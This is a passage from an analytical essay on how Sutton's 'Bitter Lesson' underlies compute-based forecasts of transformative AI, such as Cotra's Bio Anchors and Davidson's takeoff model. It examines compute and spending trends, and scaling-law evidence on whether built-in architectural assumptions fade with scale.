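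Shulman made a broader version of this argument during a debate over Cotra's report. He treated AI progress as the product of compute, human research effort and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. He judged that hardware explained more of the progress, even after allowing for how researchers adapt software to new machines. He thought a forecast should ideally use all three inputs but give the most attention to compute, the biggest source of change.

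Shulman also explained how growth in compute affects when advanced AI is likely to arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks the compute needed for advanced AI is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude. If the largest training runs grow by four orders of magnitude in a decade, they have a one in three chance of passing the requirement. If growth then slows to one order of magnitude per decade, the following decade adds only a one in twelve chance. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning a forecaster might expect advanced AI during a rapid build-up of compute, even without knowing how much it requires. Shulman set an upper limit on the range by pointing out that evolution had produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation.

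This reasoning is useful, but growth in an input is a poor measure of how much it contributes. Research adds to a stock of methods, so a staff that never grows can still improve algorithms every year. The example also assumes that the requirement falls within the range. If today's methods would fail with any amount of compute, adding more does not bring the goal closer until someone finds a better method.

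Forecasters also had to explain why data would not run out first. Barnett relied on research suggesting that developers should increase a model's parameters and its training data at about the same rate. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data. Barnett therefore expected compute to be the tighter limit in general, though he thought a lack of specialised data could delay the automation of some important tasks.

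### From the lesson to a date

The full inference from Sutton's thesis to a forecast has six steps:

1. In the long run, general methods that exploit compute outperform methods built on human knowledge.
2. With enough compute, some general method will produce transformative AI.
3. More compute lowers a model's error predictably, and lower error brings useful abilities, so a forecaster can estimate how much compute is enough.
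4. Better algorithms reduce that amount at a fairly steady rate.
5. Falling prices and growing budgets increase the amount of compute that a developer can afford.
6. Transformative AI therefore arrives at about the time when a developer can afford enough compute.

Sutton argues for the first step and for the falling prices in the fifth. Forecasters add four assumptions: that the winning method is also good enough, that the long run ends at a date they can estimate, that new algorithms act as a multiplier on compute, and that lower error means useful ability. None of these strictly follows from "The Bitter Lesson".

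A method can beat all its rivals and still fall short of the goal. Hidden Markov models were the leading approach to speech recognition for about two decades, yet they made far more mistakes than human listeners. Rohin Shah, summarising Cotra's report for the Alignment Newsletter, said its key assumption was that training a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain will likely produce transformative AI. The brain shows that some physical process can reach general intelligence with a finite amount of computation, but not that researchers have found a comparable process, which was McCarthy's objection to Moravec. Heim wrote only that growth in compute "might be sufficient" without further algorithmic progress.

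Forecasting a date from a claim about the long run requires assuming a short gap between when developers can afford the compute and when they have a working system. Sutton's history gives little reason to expect a short gap, since general methods often took 20 years or more to overtake the others. Cotra told Filan that she used the date when the compute becomes affordable as a proxy, and that the true date could be earlier or later. Developers might get there sooner by combining specialised models with some hand-written code, or later if they could afford the compute but lacked suitable data or training environments. She expected these factors to add less uncertainty than the compute requirement, for which her estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

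The third addition measures algorithmic progress and compute on a single scale. Open Philanthropy's abstract of Davidson's report defines "effective compute" as a measure that combines compute with the quality of algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic, a training run that uses it and takes 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶. The introduction to *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between Cotra and fellow forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, describes this approach as treating algorithmic advances as reductions in the compute needed. Erdil gave such models a lot of weight but thought they probably missed important considerations.

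Sutton offers only mixed support for this multiplier. His account also requires someone to find a good use for the compute, which could mean steady small savings or a rare invention that makes a new kind of system possible. Barnett tried to explain why algorithms might improve at a similar rate to hardware. Researchers had found that the two contributed about equally to progress in several fields, including chess programs and software for solving logical problems. Barnett argued that these similar contributions would be a coincidence if new algorithms came only from theoretical insight. But if many algorithms work only on powerful machines, or if researchers need compute to test their ideas, then better hardware also leads to better algorithms. He recommended accepting this explanation only tentatively. Growing research budgets could also have paid for improvements in both.

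The assumption about useful ability is the furthest from anything in Sutton's essay. Scaling laws for language models predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, but a forecaster wants to know when models will be able to do a scientist's job. Branwen calculated that, if the trend continued, a model trained with about a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have roughly 30% lower error. In an imagined dialogue about what such a model would learn, Branwen answered "I don't know" and knew of nobody who did.

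The conversion is difficult because steady improvement on the steps of a task can look like a sudden new ability on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. That rises to 60% when it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and to 90% when it succeeds at each step 99% of the time.

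Barnett expected this problem to shrink when forecasters average over many tasks. He cited research by David Owen, also of Epoch AI, which found that average scores on two broad collections of test questions rose smoothly with scale. He also argued that most valuable work involves doing many things well, so sudden jumps on single tasks should largely cancel out. This is reasonable for broad averages, but Barnett acknowledged that forecasters lacked data on how AI was improving at the vast majority of tasks in the economy. Forecasters also cannot tell from a smooth average what score would be high enough to transform the economy.

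### Karnofsky's weaker reading

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's method while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard of it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021), he wrote that the method "acts as if" developers will create transformative AI through brute-force trial and error, and as if compute is the only major obstacle. He thought the first assumption was almost certainly false and the second probably false. He expected that useful but narrow systems would attract money and data, and would become broader as their designs improved and they grew larger, until some combination of them could automate much of science.

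When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, attacked forecasts based on biology, Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions about AI development that Cotra explicitly did not make. In his view, her calculation helps to set rough limits on when transformative AI will arrive, but does not identify the most likely year. He gave his own probabilities, along with the range that he could see someone else defending:

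| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford to train models ten times the size of the human brain, even on tasks where every attempt takes an enormous amount of computation. Compute would then no longer be scarce, and people would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would take mild surprise to mean a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought that such a claim carried a burden of proof. The final numbers are his judgement, informed by the model, and the ranges are so wide that no single outcome could be strong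 evidence against them.

Karnofsky's later limits depend very little on Sutton's lesson. They do not require general methods to beat hand-built ones, because a clever hand-built system would only make transformative AI arrive sooner. Epoch AI's guide likewise describes the date for training one giant model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI by any route. Karnofsky does have to assume that brute force, or something better, will work once compute is plentiful. This is again the assumption of sufficiency, which Sutton's essay does not supply. Karnofsky allowed that large amounts of trial and error might never teach an AI some crucial tasks, in which case even a very late limit could fail.

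The argument against expecting transformative AI sooner depends more on the lesson. Karnofsky had little sympathy for putting its chance of arriving by 2036 above 50%, partly because developers might not have enough compute by then if AI had to learn from tasks that take a long time to show results. This assumes that nobody finds a way to use much less compute, and Karnofsky saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within 15 years. Sutton's history supports him to the extent that saving compute would mean building in knowledge by hand, although Sutton says such knowledge always helps in the short term, and 15 years may count as the short term. The lesson gives no reason to rule out a new general method that learns far more from each unit of compute, and Sutton founded Oak Lab to look for one.

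## How does the premise work inside the forecasting models?

Karnofsky took his limits from Cotra's 2020 report, whose method forecasters usually call Bio Anchors. For each future year, Cotra compares the compute needed to train a transformative model with the compute a developer could afford. Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the compute needed but rebuilt the estimates of what a developer could afford. Cotra assigns a probability to the claim that enough compute would be sufficient to produce a transformative model, and Davidson assumes it, but neither derives it.

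### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's target is a single trained model that, with many copies at work, would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She first estimates how much computation such a model would need to run. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she explained her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Each fires about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts a firing as one to ten FLOP, for a total of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Critics argue that such an impressive organ must do more computation than that, perhaps inside the neurons. For that computation to dominate the total, a neuron's inner workings would have to take over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse, because there are about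 a thousand synapses for every neuron.

A model built with 2020 methods would probably need more computation than the brain does, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and resolve less detail. Cotra added a couple of orders of magnitude for this inefficiency, then subtracted one because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which left 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The adjustment is a judgement, and she told Filan that it adds a lot of uncertainty to a brain estimate that is already uncertain.

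Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, because larger networks need more training data. She estimated that each parameter in a typical network accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP per input. Judging by how fast people speak, read and react, she expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Given these ranges, 10¹⁶ FLOP a second corresponds to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had.

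Cotra measures a model's training experience in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second, which for text is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's guide. The effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model learning to predict the next word, this is about a second, because the next word immediately shows whether the prediction was right. For a skill such as running a research project, it could be months.

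Cotra combines these quantities in one formula:

Train FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Cotra's central value |
|---|---|---|
| Train FLOP | Compute needed to train the model with 2020 methods | The result |
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| H | Effective horizon, in subjective seconds | Anywhere from 1 to 10⁹ |
| P | Number of parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| K and α | Constants of the scaling law that converts parameters into the amount of experience needed | About 1,700 and 0.8 |

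Training a model with P parameters requires K·P^α pieces of experience, each one horizon long, where K is a constant. If α is 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many pieces. If it also takes ten times as much compute to run, training it takes about 63 times as much compute.

Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had managed it, since the result would not have been worth the money. Her explanation is reasonable, but we would see the same failure if the method did not work however much compute was used.

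For a transformative model with a horizon of about nine hours (32,000 seconds), multiplying the central values gives roughly 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for this case is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, probably because she combined probability distributions instead of single values.

### Six hypotheses and a date

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Plenty of useful work has a short horizon. She thought customer service, for instance, could be learned mostly from exchanges lasting seconds or minutes. Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution gave animals that ability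 by favouring the better learners, and it may take a whole generation to show which of two animals learns better.

She also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a move that looks good now, without waiting to see how it turns out. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills that a model learns over short periods may carry over to longer ones. For example, OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had a horizon of only two minutes but beat top players in matches of about 20 minutes.

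Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses based on other biological quantities, then estimated the probability that each of the six correctly described the minimum compute needed.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
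| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | No estimate | 10% |

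Cotra's lifetime estimate started at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. She raised it a thousandfold, partly because models need far more experience than people do. She raised it again because, if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already. For her evolution estimate, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with roughly the brain of a nematode worm.

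Cotra made three forecasts to turn the compute requirement into a date. As Epoch AI's guide summarises them, better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her calculation starts from a $1 billion run in 2025 and gives an 8% chance that the necessary compute will be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

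### Where the lesson enters Bio Anchors

The premise enters Cotra's model when she assigns probabilities to how much compute would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms and architectures. She puts about 80% on the long-horizon amount or less being enough, and about 90% on the evolution amount or less. If even the evolution amount would not be enough, she assumes that nobody builds transformative AI this century.

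These claims are about sufficiency, so they go beyond Sutton's thesis and are closer to the scaling hypothesis. Cotra's main evidence is that simple variants of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error, had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour. Missing abilities, such as learning new skills quickly, might only require larger models. She also compared training with evolution. By her estimate, all the computation that went into AlphaStar is less than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. Yet AlphaStar plays StarCraft, while the first animals with neurons were probably something like tiny jellyfish.

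To support the 90% figure, Cotra argues that the evolution hypothesis allows for a training run almost 20 orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. She sees little reason to think that even experts could confidently say such a run would fail. But nobody has seen a run that large succeed. Evolution was one very large search that found general intelligence, but a developer would need both the compute and an environment that rewards general intelligence.

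Cotra could see someone lowering the 80% to about one in three, though not much further. If nearly all of her 47% chance by 2050 comes from the long-horizon hypothesis and those that require less compute, scaling that chance down in proportion leaves about 20%. A reader can therefore accept every figure for brains, prices and budgets and still reach a very different date by doubting that 2020 methods would have been enough.

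The low probability Cotra gave the genome hypothesis reflects Sutton's claim that building in knowledge by hand is a poor bet. The genome is a compact set of instructions for a brain that can learn, so a designer who matched it would need far fewer parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could do this quickly, because cutting the parameters so drastically would be a step from machine learning toward ordinary programming and would require "much more specific knowledge on the part of researchers". By her estimate, if the hypothesis were true, a model that learns video games like a person would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but researchers who had tried for similar abilities had not succeeded.

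In this part of the model, accepting the lesson makes the forecast later. The long-horizon hypothesis requires about 30,000 times as much compute as the genome hypothesis, although both assume that the AI must learn over long periods. The extra compute is used to find through training what a good designer might have built in. Anyone who thinks researchers will discover the right structure to build in should expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra does, provided that ordinary scaling would also have worked.

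### Davidson's model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures the step from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. It weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020, and counts a task as automatable only if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Davidson was less concerned about the cost of running the AI, because he estimated that renting as much computing power as a human brain has would cost about $10 an hour.

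He measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

Effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of software, FLOP per dollar and spending, where software means the efficiency of the training algorithms relative to 2020. Because the three terms multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add. Effective compute would grow ninefold in a year when software doubled, FLOP per dollar rose by 50% and spending tripled.

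The premise enters the model through Davidson's first assumption. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report states it as "Some amount of compute would have been sufficient to train AGI" with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. (Here AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks.) Specifically, he assumes that experts in 2020, given that much compute, could have designed a successful training run after two to five years of experiments. He also assumes that better software "merely" reduces the compute needed, so AGI comes from improving and enlarging present methods, without a new paradigm. Whether algorithms act as a multiplier on compute is a separate dispute. Davidson lists the first assumption among the limitations of his framework, but the model can't produce a date for AGI if that assumption is false.

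Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In his best-guess scenario, 10³² FLOP is enough to automate 20% of tasks, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence for the size of that gap is weak, and he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements that large might take AI from automating 20% of tasks to AGI. Two such increases multiply compute by about five orders of magnitude. Comparing intelligence with brain size in people suggests a gap of only about two.

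Davidson then estimated how quickly developers would cross the gap. He expected investment to rise sharply once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake up". At first, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year, because developers could give the largest run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stopped rising, growth would slow to about two and a half times a year. At these rates, crossing four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. A calculation that includes more bottlenecks gives twelve years.

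AI automation shortens this to about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. With unlimited AI workers, output might rise eightfold, but the remaining human tasks would still limit it. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, which leads to more automation. When Davidson ran the model many times with randomly varied inputs, the median time was about three years. His median date for AGI is 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors, even though he uses the same distribution of training requirements. He attributes about six years of the difference to automation.

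Sutton treats cheaper computation as a trend that researchers can rely on. In Davidson's model, it depends on research spending. He estimated from past data that each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research doubles the FLOP per dollar about five times. For software, each doubling of total research spending doubles efficiency about one and a quarter times. Human research is therefore a major input to a model that people often call compute-centric.

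### An illustration without AI automation

A simple calculation shows how the requirement and the growth rate together produce a date. It leaves out AI automation and assumes constant growth, so it is an illustration, not a forecast by Cotra or Davidson.

Suppose that the largest training run so far used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in Open Philanthropy's summary, and that AGI requires 10³⁶. The gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude (the summary gives 7.5, apparently by mistake). The number of years needed to cross it is the gap divided by the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.56 orders of magnitude annually, and crossing the gap takes about 21 years. If it grows 10.7-fold, it gains 1.03, and crossing takes about 11 years.

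The slower rate lies between the two rates in Davidson's simple calculation. The faster rate is close to what a developer would get if each year it increased training compute fivefold and better algorithms doubled the effectiveness of that compute. The table also shows results for a requirement a thousand times lower or higher.

| Requirement | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
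|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 15 | 8 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 21 | 11 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 26 | 14 |

Because growth is exponential, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one, so a forecaster can know very little about the requirement and still name a decade. Changing the growth rate moves the date by about ten years if the requirement is 10³⁶, so the rate deserves at least as much study. It received less in Bio Anchors. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out, Cotra said she had spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending.

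Predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament show how much those inputs matter in her full model. The tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's requirement but uses the superforecasters' predictions for the other inputs. The chance that a developer can afford the compute by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%, and the median moves from 2050 to about 2090. The other inputs alone add those 40 years, with no change to the assumptions about brains or the bitter lesson. The comparison doesn't test whose inputs were more accurate.

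### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

Sutton attributed the growth of compute to computation getting cheaper, but this accounts for the smaller part of the growth in the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's 2023 figures, the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010, while hardware performance has improved about 1.35-fold a year. Over ten years, the first rate compounds to a factor of about 1.7 million and the second to about 20. The remaining factor of 85,000 came from using more chips, running them for longer and using more of their capacity, and most of that costs money. If buyers paid more for the better chips, cheaper computation contributed less than the factor of 20.

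Cotra expected spending to keep growing faster than the price of compute fell. She assumed that between 2025 and 2040, the amount of compute a dollar buys would grow 64-fold, while the budget for the largest training run would grow about 180-fold. A forecaster who wants to use Sutton's historical pattern must therefore also predict how much investors will spend. Prices can keep falling for decades because chipmakers compete, but a budget can grow quickly only until it takes up a noticeable share of the economy. Cotra assumes the rapid growth ends at 1% of the largest country's GDP, and Davidson assumes it ends at about 1% of world GDP.

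Brooks was right that Moore's law was slowing, but forecasts of AI compute did not depend on it alone. An improvement of 1.35-fold a year means a doubling in about two years and four months. That is longer than the 18 months on Sutton's slides but far shorter than the 20 years that, according to Brooks, some computer architects expected for a single chip. Much of the improvement came from better chip architectures, not just smaller transistors. Engineers had to design those architectures, so Brooks's complaint about hidden human effort also applies to the hardware.

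The more serious threat is that spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace. In 2025, Epoch AI asked why investors who believed the bitter lesson would not put all their money into compute at once. One economic model implied that the best choice would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI called dubious. Epoch AI answered that the costs are enormous and the returns uncertain, so investors prefer to increase compute perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue.

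Each step up in scale takes longer than the last. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At about $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times moved the estimate to about 2035.

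Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if a developer uses a larger share of its chips for training. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. It also noted that developers can shorten the delays, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days rather than the typical one to two years. Epoch AI accepted that the slowdown could be smaller than it estimated, but did not expect such measures to prevent it.

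In the earlier illustration, the growth in effective compute would take about 20 years instead of 11 if budgets stopped growing after five. Effective compute would grow 10.7-fold a year for those five years. If chips then still improved 1.35-fold a year and algorithms still doubled in efficiency each year, it would grow 2.7-fold a year, and the last 6.4 orders of magnitude would take almost 15 years. Even 20 years may be too short without AI automation, because Epoch AI expects researchers with less new compute to run fewer or smaller experiments and so find better algorithms more slowly. Davidson's automated researchers would instead speed up algorithmic progress, if they arrived before budgets stopped growing.

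## Do built-in assumptions matter less as compute grows?

Cotra and Davidson estimate how much compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020. The dates they forecast therefore depend on how far a better-designed model could reduce that amount, and on whether that reduction would shrink or grow as models get larger. Sutton expects the value of built-in assumptions to fade. Researchers can check this by training models with and without an assumption at several levels of compute and measuring how quickly errors fall as compute grows. In image recognition, the assumptions behind convolution stopped giving an advantage once there was enough data. But in a 2025 test on molecules, models with more symmetry built in gained more from every increase in compute.

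### What a scaling law measures

In its simplest form, a scaling law gives a model's error, or loss, as:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the limit that the loss would approach with unlimited compute. The rest of the formula is the gap between the loss and that limit. A sets the size of the gap, and the exponent b sets how quickly it closes as compute grows.

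Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted laws of this kind to transformers, the family of self-attention networks that includes GPT-3. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They left out E because they saw no sign that their models were approaching a limit. When they spent compute as efficiently as possible, b was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and a thousand times the compute lowers it by 29%.

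Almost all of these models were transformers, and most read passages of the same length. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of the network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. This is good evidence that the proportions of a transformer matter little, but much weaker evidence about architecture in general. They also trained some LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

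Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A scaling law describes a training recipe as well as an architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the architecture fixed but matched the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the adjustments during training, to the length of each run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every length, which understated how well short runs could perform. The correction changed the recommendation for developers with ten times the compute from 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the training tokens to about 3.2 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla,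 then beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitted numbers were wrong, because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early and the published figures were too coarsely rounded. Their corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.97, of which the limit accounts for 1.82. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92, cutting the gap above the limit by a third but the total loss by less than 3%.

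The limit is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated it at 1.69, and the difference between the two estimates is most of the gap that remained between Chinchilla's loss and the limit. Text contains some randomness, which no model could predict whatever its architecture. But as the blogger nost (2021) pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you*, models might stop improving before reaching the limit because the remaining patterns are too hard for them. A better architecture could help them learn those patterns.

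Extending these curves also calls for caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the runs in the original data that used less compute, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The formula had described the full dataset well, but it predicted the larger runs poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A forecast of transformative AI has to extrapolate much further than a factor of 50.

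### Offset, exponent and limit

A better design can reduce the offset A, raise the exponent b or lower the limit E, and these changes have very different consequences. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary design has E = 1, A = 1 and b = 0.15, with compute counted in multiples of some starting amount, and a researcher builds in an assumption that improves one of the three numbers. The table shows how many times as much compute the ordinary design would need to match the improved one.

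| Improvement | At the starting compute | At 1,000 times as much | At 1,000,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falls from 1 to 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| b rises from 0.15 to 0.20 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| E falls from 1 to 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 38,000 |

Halving A saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Even a hundredfold saving would bring a forecast date forward by only two to four years at the growth rates in the earlier illustration. Raising b saves no compute at first, but saves more with every increase in scale. Lowering E eventually matters most. Beyond about five million times the starting compute, the improved design's loss is below the lowest loss the ordinary design can reach with any amount of compute.

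In these terms, Sutton predicts that built-in knowledge lowers A but also lowers b or raises E, so the general method starts out worse but later does better. A false assumption can easily raise E by ruling out the best solution, as SIFT's hand-designed image features did. There is less reason to expect an exactly true assumption to become a handicap, because it doesn't rule out the best solution.

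Many researchers hold a milder view than Sutton's. They think that all reasonably capable architectures have the same scaling exponent on a given task, so the choice of architecture changes the loss only by a constant factor. If they are right, forecasters can largely ignore architecture, apart from a one-time reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

### Image recognition

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested image recognition without most of the assumptions built into convolution. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and processes them the way a language model processes words. It has to learn from the training pictures which patches are next to each other.

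Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" after training vision transformers and convolutional networks on 9 million, 30 million, 90 million and about 300 million labelled pictures. With 9 million, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that took about as much compute to run. With 90 million or more, it did better. On the full collection, vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks to reach the same performance. Hybrids that began with convolution slightly outperformed pure transformers at small amounts of compute, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

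This is the crossover that Sutton predicts, but the convolutional networks in the comparison were of an older design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised convolutional network that matched or beat Swin transformers of similar size, even after training on a large set of images. Researchers also kept using convolution in hybrids with self-attention. The largest model in *CoAtNet* (2021), one such hybrid, reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet with about two-thirds of the computation used by ViT-G/14, a leading vision transformer that scored 90.45%.

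Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then tested whether convolutional networks keep up at much larger budgets. They trained a family of these networks, called NFNets, on about four billion labelled pictures without changing the architecture. The loss fell along a straight line when they plotted it against compute on logarithmic scales, as it does for transformers. After further training on ImageNet, their largest network was about as accurate as vision transformers that had used similar compute:

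| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated training compute, in thousands of TPU-v4 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from earlier papers, which used a somewhat smaller set of pictures, and estimated how long those models would take to train on the same chips. The NFNets' designers had also optimised them for these chips. Because all four models get about nine pictures in ten right, the comparison could miss a modest difference in exponents.

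Smith and colleagues wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson" because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That result fits Sutton's emphasis on compute, but it does not support his claim that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress. Convolution's built-in assumptions helped these networks when images were scarce and made little difference when images were plentiful.

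One reason built-in assumptions matter less as compute grows is that general networks learn much of the same structure themselves. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports how consistently vision models respond when a picture is shifted or otherwise transformed. Larger models, more data and modern training methods improved consistency much more than an architectural fix designed for the purpose. But the models were less consistent on new pictures than on their training pictures, and the gap was wider for unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Scaling may therefore be a poor substitute for a built-in rule when a system has to work in unfamiliar conditions.

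### Language

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures by training over 100 language models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the designs improved at clearly different rates as compute grew. The plain transformer improved the most, although other designs sometimes beat it at a particular size.

The Performer replaces full self-attention with an approximation that needs less compute on long passages. When Tay and colleagues moved from a model of about 220 million parameters to one of about 740 million, the plain transformer's prediction error fell by 8.4% and the Performer's by only 2.7%. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search designed, did well at small sizes but lost its advantage in larger models. ALBERT, which saves memory by reusing parameters in every layer, became worse at answering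 questions as it grew. Its score on one standard test fell from 64 to 27 between the middle and largest versions.

These results are evidence against the view that architecture changes only the offset. They fit Sutton's argument better, since the simplest design improved fastest. But they don't test the effect of building in human knowledge of language, because the Performer and ALBERT were designed to save computation or memory, not to encode theories of grammar. Tay and colleagues also trained models of every size for the same number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that larger models need more training data, so a better balance between size and data might change the slopes.

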